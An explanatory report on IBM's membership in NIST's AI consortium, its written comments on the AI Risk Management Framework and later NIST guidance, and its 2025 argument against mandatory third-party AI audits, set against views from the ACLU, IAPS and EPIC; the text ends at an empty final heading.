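# IBM in NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium and its input on the AI Risk Management Framework

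## NIST's AI consortium and IBM's place in it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Commerce Department that develops measurements, standards and technical guidance. Congress created it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its work has since expanded from weights and measures to include building materials, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so it cannot license a model, order a product off the market or fine a developer. Ignoring its AI guidance is not in itself illegal.

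IBM, which sells software, computers and consulting mostly to businesses and governments, has tried to shape NIST's AI guidance since 2021. It commented on NIST's main AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, while the agency was drafting it, commented again in 2024 on work that President Biden had ordered, and offered its AI Ethics Board as an example of good practice. It also belongs to a consortium of companies, universities and advocacy groups that NIST assembled to help measure AI.

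### The framework and the executive order

NIST's voluntary guidance matters because companies write it into contracts with their suppliers and legislators borrow from it. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, let a company defend itself in part by showing that it had followed NIST's AI framework. According to Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium*, Laurie Locascio, NIST's director at the time, argued that voluntary standards which American industry adopts can grow into international ones.

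NIST cannot compel companies to follow its guidance, so it needs them to want to use it. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, Locascio explained that an inclusive process increases "buy-in", so that organisations go on to use the guidance, and gave the AI Risk Management Framework as a recent example. This process lets a firm like IBM be heard, but does not let it veto what NIST writes.

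The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023, is a method for finding and handling the risks of an AI system, and any organisation that builds or uses one can apply it. A bank that wants a model to screen loan applications, for example, would work through the framework's four functions. Under "govern", the bank decides who is responsible for the system, who may approve it and what rules staff follow. Under "map", it works out what the model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, such as refusing people who would have repaid. Under "measure", it tests how often the model errs, whether it errs more for some groups and how it performs on unusual data. Under "manage", it uses the results to decide which risks to fix first, which to accept and whether to drop the system. Governing applies throughout the other three functions, and the bank is meant to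 repeat the work as the system and its uses change. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, giving NIST several new tasks. One was to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), according to SoS-VO's *NIST Seeks Collaborators for Consortium Supporting Artificial Intelligence Safety*. PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government's Consortium on Safety* lists further duties: guidelines for evaluating models and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws; help with consensus standards; and testing environments.

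NIST published the companion to the framework, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. In it, NIST cited public feedback and consultations through a Generative AI Public Working Group, an open body separate from the consortium. A company could therefore give NIST input through several channels at once, which makes it harder to trace a sentence in the guidance to one member of one group.

| Date | Event |
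|---|---|
| July 2021 | NIST issues a request for information, a public notice inviting answers to listed questions, before drafting the AI RMF |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes AI RMF 1.0 |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 2 November 2023 | NIST invites organisations to join the consortium |
| 8 February 2024 | The Commerce Department launches the consortium, with IBM as a member |
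| July 2024 | NIST publishes the Generative AI Profile |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 29 May 2026 | NIST renames the consortium and changes its scope |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" |

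### How an organisation joined, and what it could decide

NIST set out the terms for joining in a Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). An applicant sent a letter of interest describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services or data it would use. If NIST accepted the letter, the organisation signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard contract under which an outside body works with a federal laboratory. Organisations that could not legally sign a CRADA could join under a different agreement, at NIST's discretion.

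The notice mentions no membership fee. Members were to contribute expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure for projects, or space for visiting researchers and workshops. Expertise had to be in at least one of 17 areas, including AI safety, red-teaming, fairness and economic analysis.

NIST chose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis. It had received more than 600 by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the first cohort had a little over 200 members. Applicants not yet chosen remained under consideration. Admission was therefore somewhat selective, but it depended on whether an organisation had something to contribute rather than on how responsibly it had behaved.

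Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024 as part of the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit within NIST. In its launch release, NIST promised guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and the watermarking of synthetic content. The first working groups covered the same five topics. The Federal Register notice had given the consortium nine tasks, some much broader. One was guidance on how the parties involved over an AI system's life depend on each other. This bears on how to divide duties between the company that builds a system and the company that deploys it. IBM had been calling for such a division since 2020.

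The notice gives consortium members very little authority over these efforts, although it calls the consortium "responsible for" them. It does not provide for a vote on what NIST publishes. NIST warned applicants that it could not guarantee it would use their submissions or products, and it expected them to work alongside its staff under the CRADA. Members could supply a test, argue for a definition or help with a draft, but NIST decided what went into the guidance and published it under its own name.

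### What the public record holds on IBM

IBM was in the consortium's inaugural cohort. NIST (2024) listed five members of that cohort as provisional, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters, but IBM was not one of them. Given the entry rules, it is safe to infer that IBM sent a letter of interest, that NIST accepted it and that the two signed an agreement.

PYMNTS printed a launch statement from Arvind Krishna, IBM's chairman and chief executive. He predicted that the new institute would play a critical part in making sure people use American-made AI responsibly and can trust it. "IBM is proud to support the institute through our AI technology and expertise," he said, and he commended Raimondo and the administration for "making responsible AI a national priority". The notice asked every member for technology and expertise, and Krishna's statement doesn't commit IBM to any particular model,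 dataset, team or task. It appeared beside a similar statement from Meta's Nick Clegg. It shows that IBM's leadership publicly backed the project, but it is launch-day publicity.

After that, NIST's notices, releases and member lists name no IBM contribution to a working group or a finished document. They give little more detail about other members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear what the group was doing. This fits poorly with NIST's promise in its 2023 notice that the work would be "open and transparent".

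Members cannot fill the gap, because the agreement NIST drew up in 2026 lets them describe their participation in public only in fixed wording, which NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* reproduces. The approved text states that the member is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, and that NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses any. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publishing them. IBM's silence is therefore weak evidence that it did nothing. Some records must exist, since NIST requires each CRADA to name everyone who takes part for a member, however informally, but those are contracts and not published minutes.

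Another reason membership alone is weak evidence of influence is that the consortium's members wanted different things from NIST. The 2024 list includes IBM's competitors Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as a labour organisation (the AFL-CIO Technology Institute), a privacy group (the Electronic Privacy Information Center) and firms that audit AI systems. Two trade associations that represent IBM, BSA | The Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, were also members, so IBM was not the only member representing its interests. IBM's written comments are a better place to look for influence, because readers can at least compare a dated request with a published text.

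### New names and new terms

In its 2023 notice, NIST had described the consortium as "in service of" Executive Order 14110. When Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the consortium lost its stated purpose, but the members' agreements remained in effect. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. In it, NIST no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

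A later note in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. CAISI stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the consortium the new task of establishing a measurement science that would promote the development of AI.

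NIST carried this out on 29 May 2026. It renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members, in what FedScoop called the first news of the consortium in some time. In the new Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) rested the work on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, on Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 and on the Action Plan. The notice puts the consortium's membership to that point at more than 280 organisations. In its release NIST announced six task groups:

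- one on "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing and evaluating AI, which NIST will pass to private standards bodies to finish
- one on annotation, to build tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts for ARIA, an existing NIST evaluation programme
- one on evaluation methods, to find the gaps in the science of testing AI
- one called BENGAL, with the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models
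- one on documentation cards, which are standard templates for describing datasets, models and systems
- one on chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium

The release does not list any group's members, so it does not show which group IBM is in, if any.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but their agreements were to be amended. Members must sign the amendment according to the release, but only "may be asked" to according to the Federal Register notice. By late July NIST had sent drafts to all original members whose CRADAs were still active, and it expected work to resume in earnest in August.

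The change in priorities is clearest in the expertise NIST seeks from members. Its current invitation page lists 11 areas, down from 17 in the 2023 notice. The list no longer includes AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming or socio-technical methods, and it now includes security vulnerabilities. Two and a half years earlier, Krishna had praised the Biden administration for putting responsible AI first.

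The terminology has since changed again. Trump's order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but leaves legal definitions alone for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have followed the order unevenly. At NIST, CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the center's page still uses the old acronym in places. The AI RMF has kept its name, even on NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). According to that page, a version of the framework for critical infrastructure is at the concept stage.

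IBM is still a member of the consortium, according to the list NIST updated on 20 October 2026. The list has about 190 entries, well short of the 280 or more organisations that NIST says the consortium brought together. The missing organisations include the AFL-CIO institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three 2024 members that specialise in auditing AI (BABL AI, ForHumanity and O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing). NIST does not explain the absences, which could be due to expired agreements as easily as to disputes. The list also does not distinguish members that have signed the 2026 amendment from those that have not, so it does not show whether IBM has accepted the new terms.

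## IBM's advice on the AI Risk Management Framework, 2021 and 2022

IBM wrote to NIST at least twice about the AI RMF while the agency was developing it. On 7 September 2021 it answered a request for information that NIST had issued before any draft existed, and on 22 April 2022 it commented on the initial draft, which NIST had released that March. NIST also took comments on a concept paper it published in December 2021, but it is unclear whether IBM sent any. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) mentions an earlier reply to the concept paper by the same researchers. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), one of the trade groups that represent IBM, also mentioned its own reply. IBM's 2022 letter mentions no such reply, but it doesn't mention IBM's 2021 letter either, so the omission is only weak evidence that IBM didn't comment on the concept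 paper.

### Risk that depends on the use

IBM (2021) argued that managing AI risk is hard because the work is spread over many companies. It gave four reasons: the parties' roles vary between business arrangements, technology business models change quickly, AI models change with their context, and the technology is so versatile that many of the worst risks depend on how people use it. Some risks appear only far downstream, where the original developer may not see them.

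The same reasoning underlies "precision regulation", a policy that Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc set out for IBM in January 2020 and that IBM cited in both letters. It calls for governments to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself. A language model would face few rules if it sorted a warehouse's email, but more if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

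IBM has a commercial interest in this view. It told NIST that many of its AI products are general-purpose tools that customers train with their own data, so duties tied to a system's use will often fall on those customers. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) agrees that developers often lack information about how others may use their systems.

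IBM also proposed definitions of four terms in 2021, so that everyone would work from the same vocabulary:

- Explainability is a system's ability to give "a human-interpretable explanation for its predictions".
- Transparency is its ability to share information on how developers designed and built it. IBM added that this does not oblige companies to reveal source code or trade secrets.
- Fairness is the equitable treatment of individuals or groups, where the meaning of "equitable" depends on the context.
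- Robustness is the ability to handle abnormal inputs and to respond well to deliberate attacks.

NIST adopted none of these as written. In version 1.0 it separated explainability (how a system works) from interpretability (what its output means), took its definition of robustness from an international standard, and covered deliberate attacks under security. After the second draft, it did add that transparency measures should consider "the need to safeguard proprietary information", which is close to IBM's point about trade secrets.

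IBM had also urged NIST to build on existing standards, citing an AI management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was preparing and the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks on the risks of their statistical models. IBM got much of what it wanted, as NIST drew many of the definitions in version 1.0 from ISO. Other commenters wanted this too, and ITI repeatedly pressed NIST to align its terms with ISO's.

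### The provider and the owner of a hiring tool

In its second letter, IBM (2022) asked NIST to call those who develop AI systems "providers" and those who deploy them "owners". If a software firm builds a model that scores job applications and sells it to a retailer, which trains it further on its own hiring records, the software firm is the provider and the retailer is the owner.

The provider can document for the buyer what data it used, how it tested the model and where the model tends to fail. The owner knows which jobs it is filling, who applies and what score gets an applicant rejected. In 2021 IBM listed bias testing among the obligations of companies that develop high-risk systems, but it wanted the owner to carry out any impact assessment required before deployment.

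The distinction between developer and user is less clear once the retailer retrains the model, because the retailer has then done part of the development. If the retailer has mostly hired men, the retrained model may score women lower even though the original passed the provider's tests, and the provider may never see the result. IBM had recognised this problem in 2021, when it wrote that either the original developer or a later user might need to test for bias, depending on how sensitive the system is to new training data. It also noted that a systems integrator might combine tools from several vendors, which would give the hiring tool more than one provider.

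IBM's two letters also differ somewhat on how to define roles. In 2021 IBM warned NIST against "artificial categories" such as "users" and preferred "real-world functions", such as supplying training data or defining what a system is for. It also described a third role, the end-users who oversee and monitor a system (the retailer's recruiters, in this example). In 2022 it recommended just the two labels, although it conceded that companies do not always fit neatly into them and that responsibility should follow the work each company does.

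### What NIST changed

NIST published the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 17 March 2022 and a second draft on 18 August. Comparing these drafts with version 1.0 shows how NIST responded to IBM's four main requests from April.

| IBM's request | Initial draft, March 2022 | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the "magnitude" or "degree of" adverse impacts in defining risk | "the adverse impacts that could arise", and their likelihood | "magnitude (or degree) of the consequences", and their probability | "magnitude or degree of the consequences", and their probability |
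| Separate "provider" from "owner" | Four groups, the first being "AI system stakeholders" | "AI actors", arranged by their tasks over a system's life | "AI actors", with a new passage on developers and deployers |
| Put society-wide risks outside the framework's scope | "both enterprise and societal risks" | Same phrase, with "society" added to those who can suffer harm | Phrase gone, but "society" still among those who can suffer harm |
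| Consider a structure of design, development and deployment | Map, measure, manage, govern | Govern, map, measure, manage | Govern, map, measure, manage |

The new definition of risk is the clearest match between IBM's advice and the framework. IBM argued that the definition should cover how serious a harm is as well as how likely it is. A tool that schedules shifts and a tool that screens applicants may err equally often, but a wrong rejection denies someone a job. Both words IBM suggested, "magnitude" and "degree", appeared in the next draft.

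NIST could have found them elsewhere, though. It credited its clause on "magnitude of harm" to a 2016 circular from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and the sentence before it to ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. ITI had recommended ISO 31000's terminology in its own comments on the initial draft. NIST also went further than IBM had asked. It dropped a sentence IBM had called appropriate, which described risk as the extent to which an event affects someone negatively, and wrote that the consequences of AI can be positive, negative or both.

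NIST accepted IBM's criticism of how the framework grouped the parties involved in AI, but did not adopt IBM's proposed solution. IBM had complained that "AI system stakeholders" covered nearly everyone who designs, builds, buys or deploys a system, and that a private-sector researcher could belong to both that group and the "operators and evaluators". Avanade, a technology consultancy, also objected to the second group, because operating a surveillance system is very different from auditing one. NIST replaced all four groups with "AI actors", a term it took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* also linked the new audience section to the OECD's model of an AI system's life cycle.

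The result is a long list of tasks, including design, development, deployment, monitoring, testing and procurement, and one organisation can perform several. The list is closer to the "real-world functions" in IBM's 2021 letter than to the two labels from 2022, "provider" and "owner". Both words occur in version 1.0, but NIST doesn't define them or pair them.

A passage that NIST added after the second draft comes closest to IBM's distinction. In it, NIST observes that a company that releases a pre-trained model may see different risks than one that puts the model to a specific use. ITI had just asked NIST to simplify its terms to "developer" and "deployer", because the deployer of a general-purpose AI system largely decides how people use it. ITI also noted that some people use "provider" to mean the deployer. IBM uses the word in the opposite sense, so there is a fair reason to avoid it.

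IBM had asked NIST to acknowledge that managing risk is "a shared responsibility" whose parts depend on each party's role. Version 1.0 has very similar language, under which AI actors "share responsibilities" that differ by role. But NIST did not assign particular duties to particular parties. In the hiring example, both companies should manage the risks of what they develop, deploy or use, but the framework does not specify which must retest the model after the retailer retrains it.

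IBM had the least success with the framework's structure. It wanted NIST to simplify the functions and their many subdivisions, and recommended *Confronting Bias*, a framework that the trade group BSA | The Software Alliance had published in June 2021. *Confronting Bias* organises the work by stage, so that a company looks for sources of bias as it designs, develops and deploys a system. IBM thought this was closer to how organisations already divide responsibility. A design team, for instance, can look up its own stage and see what to do. IBM suggested in the same letter that NIST could use BSA's approach as a supplement.

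NIST kept its four functions and moved "govern" to the front. These functions describe kinds of work, not stages, and NIST lets organisations perform them in almost any order. BSA's three stages do appear in version 1.0, but as headings for what AI actors do, a scheme NIST credited to the OECD. IBM had also recommended in 2021 that NIST narrow "governance" to how organisations test, monitor and defend their measures for fairness, transparency and accountability. NIST's "govern" function is much broader and includes training, leadership, company culture and suppliers.

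### Who else could have caused the changes

NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about 90 submissions, including those from IBM, ITI, Microsoft and BSA, which also sent a chart comparing frameworks. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists BSA and ITI but not IBM. Changes that first appear in version 1.0 are therefore harder to credit to IBM than changes NIST made between March and August 2022.

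A distinctive phrase with few other likely origins would be better evidence of influence than a shared idea, and there is such evidence for some commenters on the second draft. UC Berkeley researchers proposed saying that organisations' efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and version 1.0 contains those exact words. They also asked NIST to change "use" to "use (or abuse/misuse)" in a passage on security, and NIST wrote "use (or abuse or misuse)". ITI asked NIST to mention the "lack of industry consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods", and NIST used nearly the same words, leaving out "industry".

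Neither of IBM's two letters left such a clear trace. "Magnitude" is common in definitions of risk, and "shared responsibility" has long been a stock phrase in cloud computing. IBM may have had some effect through ITI, but ITI wrote for all its members and did not say which companies its points came from.

### The dispute over society-wide risks

In the initial draft, NIST wanted organisations to manage "both enterprise and societal risks". IBM asked NIST to give guidance on risks within an organisation's "immediate purview of accountability" and to state that broader societal risks lie outside the framework's scope. IBM argued that a company can observe and identify the risks of a particular system, and that NIST can then fit its procedures to whoever is best placed to deal with them. IBM called the broader risks an important part of the larger conversation about AI, but did not say who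 should handle them.

IBM accepted NIST's division of harms into those to people, organisations and systems, so its proposal would still cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women. The case is harder when most large retailers buy the same tool. An applicant it wrongly rejects at one retailer may then be rejected at all of them, and no single retailer can see or fix this alone.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) raised this kind of case in its comments on the second draft. It argued that a tool may seem low-risk while few organisations use it, but that the risk grows with its market share, and that people against whom it is biased have effectively no recourse if every alternative works the same way. It also described feedback loops in which police who patrol a neighbourhood heavily make more arrests there, and software trained on those arrests sends them back to the same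 place. Under IBM's approach, such effects are a reason to limit the framework to what one organisation can control, while the ACLU sees them as a reason to examine the wider setting before anyone deploys the system.

The ACLU also objected that it was unrealistic to expect voluntary guidance to make a company give up profit from a tool it has paid for, especially when other people bear the harm. It added that "society" has no single tolerance for risk, since the people who build a system are seldom the people it endangers. It therefore wanted affected communities to help make decisions, and more guidance on when not to build a system. Its examples included Amazon, which scrapped a hiring program that was biased against women.

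Adding societal risks to voluntary guidance, as the ACLU requested, will not change much if companies disregard that guidance when it costs them money. The ACLU accepted that change would take a regulator or a binding agreement. Still, leaving those risks out would make them easier to overlook. Avanade, itself a business, saw a similar danger in how companies design their risk programmes. These programmes record threats to the company, so an AI risk would probably be entered without its effects on everyone else.

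The UC Berkeley researchers were more concerned about severity. They agreed with NIST that AI systems can develop unexpected properties with unintended consequences "at both an individual and societal scale", and that organisations can reduce such risks by starting early in a system's life. They urged NIST to keep its advice to stop developing or deploying a system when "catastrophic risks are present". They also pointed out that an older NIST guide to risk assessment already included a rating for catastrophic effects on individuals, organisations or society.

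NIST mostly sided against IBM. It did remove the phrase "both enterprise and societal risks" from version 1.0, but only in the round for which it lists no comment from IBM, and it kept the substance. The framework still lists society, the environment and the planet among those that can suffer harm. Under "map", organisations are to describe a system's impacts on society, and under "govern", they are to collect outside feedback on those impacts. An appendix adds that AI risks can be "bigger than an enterprise". NIST also kept the advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present, as the Berkeley researchers had wanted.

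The ACLU got less of what it asked for. NIST stopped describing the role of affected people as "consultative", but under the framework these people still only inform its main audience, and organisations consult affected communities on assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company with a high tolerance for risk could take that as permission to consult them rarely.

### The revision ordered in 2025

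The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. IBM had not asked for any of these changes. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in version 1.0, although one item under "measure" covers the environmental impact of training models. The directive most directly affects the "govern" function, where NIST asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks.

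Removing that passage would cut an idea that IBM and the ACLU both supported in some form. In 2021 IBM told NIST that a more diverse workforce can help reduce risk, and the ACLU praised NIST's emphasis on diversity in decision-making. NIST's timetable, set before the Action Plan, calls for a formal review of the framework by 2028, with input from the AI community.

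## IBM's comments under Executive Order 14110 and the dispute over outside audits

NIST began collecting advice on its tasks under the executive order with a request for information on 21 December 2023. NIST (2023) gave respondents until 2 February 2024 and up to 25 pages each, and preferred specific suggestions to general statements about the challenges of AI. It asked about four subjects:

- the risks of generative AI, and what the companion to the AI RMF should recommend for managing them
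- evaluation and red-teaming, including how to measure whether a model makes chemical or biological attacks or hacking easier
- synthetic content, including how to label AI-made material and how well the labels survive tampering
- global technical standards, and how the United States should promote them

Some of NIST's questions matched concerns that IBM had raised in 2021 and 2022. NIST asked what developers, deployers and end users should each do to manage risk. It also asked how to measure the risks when one developer refines a model that another built, as when a retailer retrains a hiring tool on its own records. On red-teaming, NIST asked what internal and external review a company needs, and how it can share information with outside testers while protecting its intellectual property.

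### IBM's three filings

IBM replied on 1 February 2024, a week before the Commerce Department launched the consortium. Its response is one of about 240 that NIST lists. In a notice that May, NIST (2024) said the responses had informed three of the four drafts it had just released: the Generative AI Profile, a report on synthetic content and a plan for global standards. The fourth draft, SP 800-218A, adapts NIST's advice on secure software development to generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. NIST said that draft was informed by a workshop held on 17 January, two weeks before IBM replied.

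IBM later commented on at least two of the drafts. NIST received IBM's comments on SP 800-218A on 31 May (NIST, 2024) and its comments on the Generative AI Profile on 2 June, the last day allowed. The evidence of what IBM wrote in the three filings is limited to a paraphrase and a quotation in Axios and part of a sentence in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity. Neither outlet quotes IBM's comments on the Generative AI Profile.

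According to Axios, IBM's February response stressed the "global harmony of standards". But Axios quotes Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, on a different point, that AI should "augment, not replace" human judgement. The request for harmony is therefore Axios's reading of the letter. That reading is plausible because IBM had urged NIST in 2021 to build on international standards, and Google and Salesforce made similar requests in the same round as IBM's February response. A company that sells one hiring tool in several countries would rather test and document it once than repeat the work for each government.

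IBM's other request is better documented. *IBM to NIST* (Livesay, 2024) quotes IBM's request for "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities for developers and deployers" throughout SP 800-218A. IBM named AI model providers, AI system producers and AI system acquirers. In the hiring example, one company might train a language model, a software firm might build the screening tool on it, and the retailer might buy the tool. These categories are more detailed than IBM's earlier "provider" and "owner", and they fit generative AI better because many firms now build products on models they did not train.

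The division matters for security as well as bias. If an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, the model provider is best placed to find them. The software firm decides which databases the tool can reach, and the retailer decides which employees can log in. If guidance assigns all of this to "the organisation", each company can assume that another has done it.

### How far NIST divided the duties

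NIST published the final versions of SP 800-218A and the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, less than eight weeks after comments closed. NIST released four publications that day in support of the order, according to its *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

IBM got part of what it wanted. NIST addressed the final SP 800-218A to producers of AI models, producers of systems that use them, and organisations that acquire those systems, which are essentially IBM's three parties. But the document does not cover deploying or operating AI systems, so the retailer can use it to question a supplier but will not find a full account of its own duties. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST noted that actions suited to developers may not suit deployers, and it listed the kinds of work that each group of suggested actions concerns, such as deployment or oversight.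 This divides responsibility more loosely than a list of duties for each company would.

It is hard to credit even this much to IBM, because NIST had asked about the roles of developers and deployers before IBM replied, and other respondents took up the question. *CAP Comment Recommends Key Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2024) summarises comments in which the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged NIST to define the duties of both groups. ExecutiveGov reported that ITI also discussed what developers and deployers should do about transparency. A company that sells AI to businesses and a think tank that wants stronger safeguards can both favour a clear division of duties, because it makes clear what the company is not responsible for and whom others should hold responsible.

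### IBM's case against mandatory audits

There is less agreement on who should check that a company has done its part. IBM gave its view on 28 February 2025, after Trump had revoked the executive order, in a letter to the National Science Foundation and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which were collecting ideas for what became the AI Action Plan. In the letter, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Montgomery asked the administration to work with Congress on a law that would override state AI laws and "refrain from mandating third-party AI audits". In a third-party audit, someone independent of the company examines an AI system or its developer.

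IBM proposed lighter controls for the uses of AI that pose the greatest risk to people:

- voluntary impact assessments and bias testing, with transparency about this "self-testing"
- definitions of high-risk and prohibited uses
- separate obligations for developers and deployers
- disclosure of when people are dealing with AI, and of the datasets that developers used to train the model

It is unclear whether "voluntary" in the first item covers the bias testing as well as the impact assessments. If it covers both, IBM's position had softened since 2021, when it called bias testing an obligation. If it covers only the assessments, IBM still accepted that the law could require companies to test for bias, as long as they could do it themselves.

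IBM offered little argument against audits themselves and relied on broader claims about regulation. It argued that existing law already covers many of the decisions people worry about, so new rules should fill only the gaps. American law, for example, already forbids a retailer to discriminate against women in hiring, whether it uses a manager or a model to screen applicants. IBM also argued that conflicting state laws would burden companies and slow American AI development. In 2023, New York City began requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. A national employer could face a different version of that rule in every state.

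IBM could also have argued that an auditor needs an agreed measure to audit against. NIST acknowledged in version 1.0 of its framework that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. Without one, a mandatory audit could produce a certificate that means little but that the company could still point to when something goes wrong. That is a good reason to develop better measures before relying heavily on audits, but the same problem affects a company's tests of its own products.

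IBM also argued that publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) serves some of the purposes of an audit, because outsiders can then examine the model, find biases and security flaws, and fix them. It cited research on "self-destructing models", a technique meant to make models harder to adapt for dangerous uses, and said this work was possible only because the researchers had open weights. IBM publishes open models itself, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

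Open weights help outside researchers with only part of the problem. In the hiring example, the base model may be open while the retailer's retrained version, applicant records and cut-off score stay private. A researcher who finds no bias in the base model will not know whether the retailer's tool rejects women unfairly. Publishing the weights also does not guarantee that anyone with the right skills will examine them. IBM also cited a March 2024 report from the think tank RAND as evidence that leading models gave bad actors no advantage in biological attacks beyond what a web search offers. That finding applied to the models of the time, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

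In the same letter, IBM wrote that the AI RMF had been an effective way to promote American AI policy abroad and had moved allies towards "more pro-innovation governance approaches". It wanted the administration to keep using the framework for this purpose, and NIST to keep promoting standards that American industry leads. In 2025, IBM emphasised persuading other countries to adopt the American approach over agreeing on a common international text. If other governments copied the voluntary framework, IBM would also avoid mandatory audits in those countries.

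### The case for outside scrutiny

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, answered NIST's December 2023 request with a different emphasis. Its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommended that outsiders who audit, evaluate or red-team AI models have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do it well.

An outside audit can fail if the auditor lacks access, independence, expertise or resources. An auditor without access may see only the test results that the company chose to share. An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Without expertise, an auditor may not recognise a dangerous capability, and without money or computing power it may run too few tests to find a rare failure. A law that merely required "an audit" would guarantee none of these conditions, so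 IAPS's recommendation is also a warning about badly designed mandates.

IAPS focused mainly on dual-use foundation models, large general-purpose models that could also help people do serious harm. It wanted their developers to plan for incidents and set thresholds for responding when a model shows dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously. It also wanted NIST to distinguish kinds of red-teaming, since companies use the word for very different tests, and to recommend realistic simulations of skilled and persistent attackers. Its advice that guidelines specify outcomes rather than particular technical methods is close to what companies usually ask for.

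IBM's letter, by contrast, focuses on decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. An auditor of the retailer's tool needs the rejection rates for men and women and enough records to explain a difference. An evaluator testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may need biologists, weeks of access and a version without the usual safeguards. IBM's argument from existing law is strongest in the hiring case, where a rejected applicant can at least sue, and much weaker for a catastrophe that a court could address only afterward.

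Even in the hiring case, the right to sue is of limited use without access to the evidence. A rejected applicant knows her own result but not how the tool scored everyone else. The retailer has those records but also a reason not to examine them closely, since a test that finds bias creates a legal problem. Transparency about self-testing would help if the retailer had to publish its results and methods, but much less if it only had to state that it had tested.

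The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted firmer rules, but outside audits were not its main request. That February, EPIC (2024) urged NIST to write "more robust and actionable standards" for transparency, accountability and data minimisation (collecting and keeping only the personal data a system needs). It argued that impact assessments, performance tests and red-teaming should apply to generative AI as they do to other systems. In its June comments on the drafts, EPIC (2024) asked NIST to involve civil society, academics and affected communities in its work on global standards. IBM and EPIC both support impact assessments, but they differ on how firm the expectations should be and how much say people outside the industry should have in setting them.

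IAPS's recommendation concerned voluntary guidance, so it does not directly contradict IBM's opposition to a legal mandate. IAPS came closer to a mandate when the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to the government. According to its *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project RFI*, IAPS suggested ways to give third-party evaluators a larger role in that reporting. OpenAI's reply to NIST took a position between those of IBM and IAPS. OpenAI cited its own internal testing and risk auditing but also urged the government to work with outside experts, Axios reported.

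### What NIST and the White House settled

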